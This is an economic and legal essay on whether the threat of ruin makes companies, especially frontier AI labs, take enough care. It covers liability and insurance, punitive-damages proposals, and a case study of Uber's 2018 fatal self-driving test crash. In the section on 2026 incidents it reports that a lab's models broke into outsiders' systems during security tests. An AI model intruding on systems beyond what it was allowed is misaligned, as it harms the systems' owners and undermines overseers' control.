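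Companies' disclosures to investors are consistent with this. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would think important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the filings of the companies involved. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk beforehand, or did so in their next filing, for 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for 2 per cent of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to its search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent.

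Fraud followed a similar pattern. Companies left out the relevant risk in 42 per cent of fraud incidents. Many of these incidents involved other people misusing the companies' systems, for example to run fake celebrity-style video advertisements on Facebook. The victims bear most of the losses, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Tesla, by contrast, had warned investors about the type of risk behind 93 per cent of its incidents. Its warnings covered accidents involving its driver-assistance features, which are easier to trace to the manufacturer.

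Companies have begun to disclose more. The share of all incidents involving a type of risk that companies left out of their disclosures fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But for harms to society, the share barely changed, from 99 per cent before 2024 to 96 per cent since.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company could spend money on a problem it never mentions to investors. The law also doesn't require companies to list harms that cost their investors nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues could not tell whether the missing harms cost the companies little or the companies had failed to report the cost.

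Companies that neglect slow harms may not be doing so because they fear a catastrophe, since a company without that fear would also have little financial reason to prevent them. Fear makes the neglect worse only if it diverts people or money from work on those harms. That is plausible in a lab with few safety researchers, but a rich company could hire a second team. Some companies also need to worry more about major accidents. BP's managers were counting slips and sprains before the explosion at Texas City, and more attention to major accidents might have saved lives.

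### How far better penalties would help

People who think fear is useful can reply that these failures come from badly designed penalties and dishonesty. In their view, a penalty that punishes companies for keeping records should be changed, and executives who lie about an accident are responsible for the lie whatever they were afraid of.

Arlen and Kraakman showed how to redesign the penalty. Suppose adequate monitoring costs M, and a company that fails to monitor is fined 2M for each offence the government detects. In their first example, a company that does not monitor can expect to pay one fine, or 2M. Monitoring costs only M, so the company will monitor. They would still make a company that monitors pay for the harm from its offences, because otherwise, as Arlen explained in her interview, it could encourage crimes, report them and keep the profits. She also opposed excusing companies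 just for having a compliance programme, which is easy to fake.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for labs, with lower penalties or immunity for those that find violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends clearer liability rules and easy, anonymous reporting to a government database. It warns that companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide investigation findings in case they become evidence of negligence, as already happens in cyber insurance.

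Such rules should help most when the government controls most of what a company would lose, and much less when disclosure alone would ruin it. A discount on the fine would not save a company that a conviction would destroy. Hamdani and Klement pointed out that a conviction can do this through lost licences, lost government contracts and damage to the company's reputation, even if the fine is modest.

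The courts would also have to decide what adequate monitoring is. Arlen and Kraakman expected this to be hardest where an industry has no standard monitoring technology, which is likely to be a problem for frontier labs. A lab that can't tell whether a court will find its monitoring adequate may still worry that its records will be used against it.

Penalties on individuals can deter misconduct when fines on companies can't. An executive whose company is about to close has nothing more to lose from a fine on it, but he can still go to prison. Arlen thought that deterring corporate crime required significant penalties for the people responsible, including senior managers. But engineers who fear prosecution may stop reporting their mistakes, which is why aviation protects many people who report theirs.

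Better penalties could also shift spending towards preventing slow harms. Allmendinger and colleagues suggested that public authorities use fines to make such harms expensive for companies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can already fine online services up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. Publicity may help too, since injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. But a regulator has to measure a slow harm before it can set a fine for it, and the company that causes the harm often has the best data.

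The appeal to honesty is strongest against deliberate concealment, because an executive who refuses to lie won't calculate whether a lie would help. It is weaker against the other problems, because a manager can decline to commission a study without lying, and an honest executive may believe that crashes deserve the whole safety budget.

Honest employees can also restrain dishonest executives. If each of the five people who knew about the software fault had a 5 per cent chance of revealing it in a year, instead of 1 per cent, the chance of discovery would rise from about 5 per cent to 23 per cent. In the first example, that would make disclosure the less damaging choice even for an executive who planned to leave in a year, but it would not change his decision if disclosure alone meant ruin.

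## The view that the threat is too small to protect the public

People who hold this view accept that fear of ruin makes companies more careful. But they think this fear gives a company no reason to prevent harm beyond the amount that would already ruin it, and that better penalties don't remove this limit.

### Harm a company cannot pay for

Shavell (1986) gave the standard economic analysis in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. He observed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, since he loses everything either way. He proved that if the law makes people pay for every accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care at all. Above that level, people take more care the more they own.

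The basic model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose an accident at the $10 billion company would do $100 billion of harm. The owner still spends $184 million on safety and leaves a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident, because he would lose only his $10 billion. If he counted the whole $100 billion, he would spend about $300 million and reduce the chance to 0.05 per cent. At $184 million, another dollar of safety spending would reduce his own expected loss by one dollar and the total expected harm by ten dollars.

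The next table assumes that the accident does $100 billion of harm whatever the company is worth, and that the company could turn its whole value into cash for the victims.

| Value of the company | Safety spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Share of the harm it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | $0 | 20% | $20 billion | 0.25% |
| $1 billion | $69 million | 5% | $5 billion | 1% |
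| $10 billion | $184 million | 0.5% | $500 million | 10% |
| $100 billion | $300 million | 0.05% | $50 million | 100% |

A company that can't pay for the harm it causes may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example was an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. In the table, the $1 billion company spends $69 million on safety and expects to lose $50 million from accidents. It will go ahead with any project that earns more than $119 million, even though the project does $5 billion of harm on average.

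Shavell found that the problem is smaller if courts hold a company liable only when it has been careless. Suppose a court requires $300 million of safety spending and excuses any company that meets that standard. The $10 billion company would still ignore the standard, because spending $184 million and facing an expected loss of $50 million would cost it only $234 million in total. But any company worth more than about $37 billion would comply. If companies were liable for every accident, a company would have to be worth $100 billion to spend that much on safety. As with monitoring, this depends on the court knowing what adequate care is.

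### Why a failing company may gamble

A company that is running out of money may not only neglect safety but also take risks that a healthy company would refuse.

Suppose a robotaxi start-up would be worth only $50 million if it spent another year testing, because a competitor would have signed up most of the riders by then. If it launches now, it will be worth $1 billion unless it has a serious accident, which would make it worthless. With a 20 per cent chance of an accident, launching is worth $800 million on average. The owners do better on average by launching unless the chance of an accident is above 95 per cent, even though pedestrians bear much of the risk and get none of the $1 billion.

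However, Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a company close to bankruptcy can also be too careful. Shavell had assumed that care takes effort, such as a driver's attention, while Beard considered care that costs money. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, explain that this matters because money a company spends on safety is no longer there for victims to claim. If the chance of an accident is 20 per cent, a dollar spent on better brakes costs the owners only about 80 cents, because one time in five they would have lost that dollar to victims anyway.

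In the basic model, this discount lowers the value at which a company stops spending from $250 million to $200 million. The discount can also push spending too high. If an accident would do $300 million of harm, the ideal safety budget is about $9 million, but a company worth $300 million would spend about $15 million.

This exception matters little for catastrophes, because it depends on a high chance of an accident and on harm not much greater than what the company can pay. At the $10 billion company, where the chance of an accident is 0.5 per cent, the discount is half a cent on the dollar. Its owner still spends about $184 million when $300 million would be right.

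*When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* finds that the excess care is also limited to measures that make an accident less likely. A company that an accident would bankrupt may neglect measures that make the accident less severe. For example, the $10 billion company could buy an emergency system that would reduce the harm from $100 billion to $20 billion. The public would be much better off, but the company would be ruined either way, so it would gain nothing from the system. A lab in this position might test its models thoroughly before release but spend very little on limiting the damage if one of them later got into other people's systems.

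### Victims who are not customers

Klein and Leffler's bond works because cheated customers stop buying. A third party, who is neither a customer nor an investor, has no purchases to withhold, so the damage to a company's reputation depends on whether its customers care about what happened to a stranger.

Pollution is a good test because the victims are often neighbours who buy nothing from the polluter. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) compared the fall in companies' market value after violations with the legal penalties they faced. Companies lost roughly as much value as the penalties would explain.

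Karpoff and his colleagues studied 478 environmental violations between 1980 and 2000, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. Share prices fell by an average of 1.69 per cent when the press first reported an allegation. In cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26 per cent of the company's value, while its shares fell by only 0.62 per cent. After excluding cases that first became public at settlement, the researchers attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but that amount was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their earlier work on fraud, where the victims do business with the company, lost reputation made up over 90 per cent of the penalty.

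*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and got the same result. In more recent cases, it found that reputational losses were still insignificant on average. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' value, so a typical violation threatened a company less than before.

Polluters are an imperfect comparison for AI companies, because an AI incident can give customers information about the product they use. A refinery that poisons a river gives drivers no reason to think its petrol will damage their engines. But a passenger who hears that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian learns something about the software that will be driving her, and a business may worry that a model which entered a stranger's computer system could do the same to its own. Customers have less reason to leave when criminals use a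 model to attack somebody else, since the attack is little guide to how well the model will do their own work. For harms of that kind, the pollution studies suggest that a company will lose roughly what the law forces it to pay.

### How much a frontier lab has to lose

Frontier labs are now worth so much that the argument about unpayable harm does not apply to most accidents. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of 19 November 2026, the day it first sold shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). In the basic model, an owner who expected an accident to destroy $1.75 trillion would spend about $443 million on safety, more than the $300 million he should spend to prevent $100 billion of harm.

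The result is different if an accident could kill a great many people. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million. If a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, nearly six times Anthropic's value on its first day of trading. Under the basic model, the company should then spend $530 million on safety. The owner would spend only $443 million, which would leave the chance of the catastrophe almost six times as high as it should be. Once damages exceed a company's value, the essay argues, the company has no financial reason to avoid causing still more harm.

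These figures make the company's incentives look better than they are, because the model assumes that every $50 million spent removes 63 per cent of the remaining danger, however much the company has already spent. Real safety work probably becomes less productive once a lab has used its best ideas.

Market value is also a poor guide to what victims could collect. A catastrophe that made people doubt Anthropic's future would destroy most of its $1.75 trillion market value before any court reached a verdict. Mowshowitz put the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of these contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere. Victims might have to compete with the company's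 suppliers for what was left.

Anthropic told investors much the same about its insurance in the share-sale prospectus it published in October. Nolan reported the company's warning that a catastrophic AI incident might be more than any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Anthropic also said its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). The warning is plausible, since no one could reasonably expect insurers to pay $10 trillion in damages.

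Anthropic also said in its prospectus that it might delay, restrict or cancel a model that needed more testing, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The company bears the full financial cost of a delay immediately, while most of the harm from the worst accidents would fall on other people.

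Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second prospectus about those. The law doesn't require more, but investors who read the whole filing would learn mainly about the harm that might affect them.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost the labs

A lab can fear losing its value only if it believes an incident would cause that loss. Investors' and customers' reactions in 2026 probably did little to encourage that belief.

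Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. Investors therefore had this information when they bought the shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day to close at $97.17. A lab can thus disclose such incidents and still sell shares at a record valuation. But investors might have paid more without the incidents, and because these did little damage, the sale does not show how investors would respond to a disaster.

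Spending on safety does not seem to have frightened investors either. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day it announced that it was postponing the training of its next model for safety reasons. Something else may have caused the rise, but an executive who expected shareholders to punish the delay would have seen no sign of it in the share price.

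The evidence about OpenAI's customers is indirect. OpenAI had serious incidents of its own in 2026, yet Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when its revenue grew by 45 per cent to $16.8 billion. He attributed this mainly to the quality of their models. He also thought customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases, and he found OpenAI's Astra impressive. OpenAI might have done even better without its incidents, but customers seem to have cared more about how well the models worked.

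Anthropic's most costly business interruption of 2026 followed a government order, with no reported accident beforehand. On 12 June, Anthropic announced it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described press reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found that Fable could reveal information about software vulnerabilities and had reported this to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said competing models could find the same ones. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal in any model that can write secure code.

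Even this had little effect on what investors would pay. Barnert, Msika and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropic Ban Forces Investor Rethink of Political Risk*, found that a contract tracking Anthropic's shares before they were listed fell by about 3.7 per cent, while other AI investments barely moved. At the valuation of nearly $1 trillion that Roytburg reported, that would be a loss of about $37 billion, but few people traded the contract, so its price is only a rough guide. Five months later Anthropic completed its record share sale.

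The order does prove that a government can switch off a lab's main products within days, a much more immediate threat than a lawsuit. David Linthicum, an analyst Roytburg interviewed, thought OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model. But a threat makes a company safer only if being careful makes the threatened event less likely. Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the administration over military use of its models, and one of the security executives complained that outsiders could not see how officials were judging the danger. If executives conclude that the next order will depend on politics, they have more reason to hire lobbyists than safety researchers.

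### Making someone else share the loss

Shavell considered several ways to make companies take account of harm they can't pay for. One is to require insurance, because companies have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If a person with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims.

Insurance can make a company safer if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. Suppose the $10 billion company has to buy $40 billion of cover, and would still expect to lose its own $10 billion if an accident happened. Its owner now has reason to take $50 billion of the harm into account, partly because each reduction in the danger lowers his premium. In the basic model, he would spend $265 million on safety instead of $184 million, and the chance of an accident would fall from 0.5 per cent to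 0.1 per cent. His premium would be about $40 million.

Compulsory insurance may do harm if the insurer can't observe how much care the company takes. Shavell showed that a fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on its behaviour would take no care, since the insurer would pay for everything. An uninsured company would at least be afraid of losing its own assets. Shavell reached the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) and added that such requirements may keep out companies with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. In his earlier article he imagined a chemical plant that might cause millions of dollars of damage but only $100,000 on average. Its owner could afford to pay for the average damage but not to keep millions in reserve.

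Insurers may lack both the expertise and the money to cover a severe incident at a frontier lab, as Anthropic warned in its prospectus. An insurer that can't tell a careful lab from a careless one will charge them similar premiums. Insurance could still help with moderate harms, such as damage to another company's computers, because these produce regular claims that insurers can learn from.

The American nuclear industry has long had this problem with the largest accidents, because the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps its liability at the maximum amount of insurance available to it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that the cap helps victims get money quickly but does nothing to limit the harm itself. They suggest that the government could offer AI companies a similar cap in return for strict safety standards. This could be good for the public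 if the standards are demanding and inspectors enforce them. Otherwise the cap would only reduce what a large company could lose in court.

Governments could also make a parent company pay for accidents at its subsidiaries. A carmaker that puts its robotaxi business in a separate $1 billion company may be able to protect the rest of its assets from victims' claims. If a court could make the carmaker pay, the people controlling the safety budget would have much more to lose. Regulators could instead require particular precautions, which works even if the company has no money. Shavell noted that regulators may not know which precautions to require, and that a company following the rules would still not pay for the harm that occurred despite them.

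### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to make labs pay for catastrophic risks while they still exist and have money. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, and he calls such risks uninsurable. He would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond what the victim lost, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals such a risk. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

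Suppose a lab worth $100 billion has a model with a flaw that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is just $10 million a year. The same flaw also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a small incident that costs someone $5 million. If courts add $9.9 billion of punitive damages to each small incident, the lab expects to pay an extra $990 million a year, which makes up the difference. The lab then has good reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on removing the flaw.

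A court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a tenfold error in that estimate would change the damages about tenfold. Weil hopes technical safety researchers will help produce the estimates.

The main objection is that labs might learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a lab might block its model from the websites where it had caused trouble without fixing what made it cause trouble. There would be fewer lawsuits and the model would look safer, but the public would lose the smaller incidents that reveal a larger danger. Weil accepted in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that this could happen. He would therefore make damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected, so that a lab pays most for incidents it can prevent only by also making a catastrophe less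 likely. This is a sensible reply, but the court would need to know how a lab would prevent an incident, which the lab itself may not know yet.

The proposal could also encourage labs to hide incidents. An incident that did $5 million of damage would cost the lab $9.9 billion if the court heard about it. Even if the court doubled that amount for a hidden incident, hiding it would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below about 50 per cent. Weil's scheme would therefore need strong protection for employees who report incidents. A discount for labs that report their own incidents would weaken the incentive he wants to create unless the court set the original damages higher.

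Some catastrophes may happen without smaller incidents first. If the flaw in the example caused a small incident only once in a thousand years, the punitive damages would have to be $990 billion, almost ten times what the lab is worth. Weil acknowledged this limit in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. He also noted that liability can't easily deal with a lab whose progress leads competitors to hurry and take less care, because a court could hardly make it pay for their accidents.

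Critics draw different conclusions from limits like these. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability addresses the central problem directly. By February 2026 his proposal combined punitive damages, liability for accidents regardless of fault, and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College announcement (2026). His critics have the better case on disasters that give no warning, since only rules that apply before an accident can affect those. But where small incidents reveal a larger danger, Weil's scheme would give a lab a reason to look for the cause, which a $5 million claim would not.

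## Did the threat of a fatal crash make Uber's self-driving unit careful?

Uber founded its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving passenger cars. On 18 March 2018, one of the group's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The unit then changed many of its methods, so comparing its conduct before and after the crash gives a rough test of whether the threat of a death had already made it careful. Much of the evidence comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

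### The danger the managers saw

The unit's leaders feared that Uber would close it, but mainly because they were making slow progress. Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in 2017, considered closing the unit, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Boing Boing (2018). He came to believe that Uber needed self-driving cars in the long run, but the Arizona team still saw his planned visit in April 2018 as a critical chance to impress him. In March the cars were failing to meet a target of 13 miles between human interventions, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*, while Waymo's had averaged almost 5,600 miles the year before. Companies test on different roads and count interventions differently, but those differences could hardly explain so large a gap.

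Later in 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees and read internal documents. The employees said the leaders feared Khosrowshahi would cancel the project and wanted to give him a smooth demonstration, which staff called "Dara's ride". Directors earned about $1 million a year, and some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had such bonuses and that it had recently ended them.

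These managers would have lost a great deal if the unit had closed, which gave them a strong personal reason to prevent a crash that might close it and an equally strong reason to avoid delay. Suppose a second person in each car would cut the chance of a fatal crash over the next six months from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but the lost mileage would raise the chance of cancellation from 30 per cent to 35 per cent. On these invented figures, a manager who wanted only to save the unit would leave the second person out.

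A fatal crash may also have seemed unlikely. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe test route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. That was far too little driving to show how often the cars would kill someone, but the lack of a death may well have reassured the managers.

Regulators gave Uber's managers little more to fear. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. Regulators quickly stopped Uber's tests in San Francisco after its cars ran red lights in December 2016, but Uber continued testing in Arizona. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) recounts that Uber at first blamed a human driver for running a light, and that it emerged only two months later that the software was at fault. Managers could have concluded from this episode that the unit would survive trouble with a regulator.

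### What the unit did without

The unit employed more than 1,000 people and was spending $600 million a year, according to Business Insider's sources, some of whom put spending closer to $1 billion. Yet it had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. The head of operations, who had no experience of safety management, managed safety alongside his other duties.

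In September and October 2017 the unit cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Until then, one operator watched the road while the other noted the software's mistakes on a laptop. A new tablet made the notes easier to enter, and the unit told the NTSB that the change let it put more cars on the road. Some employees objected. One software engineer told Business Insider that using the tablet was "like watching their cellphone 10 to 15% of the time".

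The second operator was not expensive by the unit's standards. Putting a second person beside each of the 254 operators at its Tempe centre would have required another 254 people. If each cost $60,000 a year, the total would have been about $15 million, or 2.5 per cent of a $600 million budget.

The unit also filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking phone rules and dismissed nine of them. Watching ten minutes of video a week for every Tempe operator would have taken about 42 hours, roughly one full-time job. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the fatal crash. She had driven the route 73 times and won a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Former operators told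 CityLab (2018) that they had to stay alert through long hours with little stimulation while the company pursued more mileage.

Neglect seems a better explanation for the unwatched recordings than a deliberate gamble with the unit's future, because a manager making that gamble would probably have wanted to save more than the salary of one person to watch them. The managers traded safety for mileage more deliberately when they removed the second operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, thought the managers had become complacent because the cars were performing so well. But Business Insider's sources said software leaders heard about hundreds of problems every week, so the managers had plenty of reasons to doubt the cars.

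### A warning five days before the crash

On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, a manager in the unit's testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, and its vice-president of software, Jon Thomason. The Information, which first reported the email, said Miller warned that the software was dangerous, that the company had not properly trained its operators, and that it kept some who repeatedly made mistakes.

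BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes Miller as writing that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". He said a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. One had driven along a pavement for several metres, and another had avoided a collision only because the driver in the next lane swerved. Managers sometimes left the records of such near misses unread for days or weeks. Miller wanted Uber to stop testing after every accident, review even minor incidents immediately and cut its fleet by up to 85 per cent. According to Gizmodo, Miller, who had previously worked at Waymo, thought Waymo might have grounded its entire fleet for weeks over the pavement incident.

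Miller's account has some weaknesses. When the email became public, he was working for a start-up led by Anthony Levandowski, whom Uber had fired, though he wrote the email before the crash. His figures are also hard to reconcile with the unit's records, which listed only 37 crashes and other incidents with the software driving in the 18 months before Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's. Damage every other day would mean about 14 incidents in February alone. Miller may have counted minor scrapes or damage that occurred while a person was driving, or the records may have been incomplete.

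The executives had only five days to respond, too little time to retrain operators or rewrite software. But they could have grounded all the cars the day after Miller wrote, as the unit did the day after Herzberg died. Instead, a few days before the crash, Uber executives left a summit convinced that the company should press ahead, according to New York Times reporting carried by ABC15.

Miller clearly thought somebody might get hurt. According to employees and investigators, the leaders worried about cancellation, ride comfort and mileage. There is little sign that they asked what a death would do to the unit.

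### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour, just below the speed limit, when its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, switched between the two several times, and then classified her mostly as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane, and did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

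The developers had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks. It could predict such a crossing only if it consistently recognised someone as a pedestrian and tracked their movement. The unit knew that people crossed outside crosswalks, because it trained its operators with motorised dummies that did this, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians on the road. The unit relied on the operator in the driver's seat to handle the hazard, then reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

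The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. As designed, it then waited one second to check that the danger was real and give the operator time to act. If a crash was unavoidable by then, it was designed to slow the car gently and sound an alarm, but not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

The designers had a safety reason for the delay. A car that brakes hard for a shadow can cause a crash behind it, and in 25 of the unit's 37 recorded incidents another vehicle rear-ended one of Uber's. But Business Insider found that in November 2017 engineers announced they were switching off emergency manoeuvres, two days after a product manager had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end demonstration. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother.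 Whatever the motive, the design was safe only if the operator was alert and ready to brake, and the unit had recently removed the colleague who might have noticed an inattentive operator.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, found on a test track that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed the frequency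 of their own radars and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. Both problems could have been solved earlier if the unit had given its engineers time to work on them.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to avoid the crash. It named her distraction as the probable cause. It found that the unit's poor oversight and risk assessment contributed, and traced both to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

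The board considered Vasquez's distraction unsurprising, citing decades of research showing that people are very bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails and get worse as the machine improves. A company that relies on human attention as its last safeguard has to keep checking that people are paying attention, and the unit had the equipment to do so.

### What the unit changed after the crash

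Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city on 19 March 2018. A week later Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. The unit carried out an internal review, commissioned an outside one, and resumed road tests of its software on 20 December. The NTSB's findings allow a comparison of the unit's methods before and after the crash.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
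|---|---|---|
| People in each car | One | Two |
| Checks on attention | Supervisors occasionally viewed recordings | Cameras alerted the operator and a supervisor within seconds |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |
| Pedestrians outside crosswalks | Software did not assume they might cross | Software allowed for a crossing |
| Imminent collision | Software waited a second, then braked hard only if it could prevent the crash | Software braked hard without waiting, even if only to soften the impact |
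| Volvo's emergency braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Responsibility for safety | Head of operations | Separate department under an experienced safety manager |

The unit also limited its road tests to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, and any employee could now ask it to suspend testing over a safety concern. It began building a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards, deciding how to control them and checking that the controls work. It expected this work to take four or five years. When its engineers simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This was Uber's own test of a crash its engineers had already studied closely, so it is only modest evidence of how the cars would handle other dangers.

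The NTSB concluded that the second operator and the attention monitoring began to address the weaknesses that had contributed to the crash. It thought the organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, and recommended that Uber finish the safety management system.

Several employees told Business Insider in late 2018 that Meyhofer and most of his lieutenants were still in charge and that the culture had hardly changed. In September, six months after the crash, his senior team heard that they needed "to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019". Khosrowshahi told staff that the company had "screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. In a later staff survey obtained by Business Insider, employees felt good about the safety of the cars but were stressed. Some insiders doubted that Uber had fixed the problems behind its earlier practices. The unit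 had probably made its testing much safer without making it easy for employees to disagree with their managers.

These reforms were expensive compared with the precautions the unit had skipped. The unit's budget was $600 million a year, or about $450 million for the nine months when it did not test its software on roads. That is some 30 times the estimated cost of the extra Tempe operators for a whole year. The engineers kept working, so Uber did not waste all that money, but it lost that time for road testing while Waymo launched a commercial service.

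The cars had been no less dangerous the week before the crash, but the crash proved to the managers that a test car could kill someone. Once testing had stopped, adding a second operator also no longer reduced the unit's mileage. Uber had promised not to resume until Pennsylvania's transport department authorised it, and federal investigators were telling the unit about problems as they found them. Some of the improvement therefore came from outside pressure and new information, rather than from managers becoming more afraid.

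### Who was punished

In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter.

Vasquez had broken a clear rule, and Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road. But Vasquez had not made the decisions to send operators out alone, leave the recordings unwatched or switch off the Volvo's automatic braking. Arlen's argument for penalties on individuals depends on those penalties also reaching senior managers, because they control the safety budget. An executive at another company could conclude from this case that a court would punish the operator. According to Business Insider, some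 Uber staff made a similar judgement by blaming Vasquez for everything or dwelling on the fact that Herzberg was homeless and had taken drugs.

### Why Uber gave up the unit

In December 2020 Uber agreed to transfer the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received about a quarter of the combined company. Whether this counts as ruin depends on how far Uber was forced into the deal, and the crash was only one of the pressures on Uber.

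The best evidence for blaming the crash is that Uber's executives, according to ABC15, were enthusiastic days before it but divided within months, with one camp urging Khosrowshahi to find partners or even sell the unit. The crash also delayed a taxi service that Uber had hoped to launch in Arizona by December 2018.

However, the deal came almost three years after the crash. In April 2019, Toyota, the car-parts maker Denso and SoftBank's technology fund had agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, which suggests that the crash had not destroyed confidence in the business.

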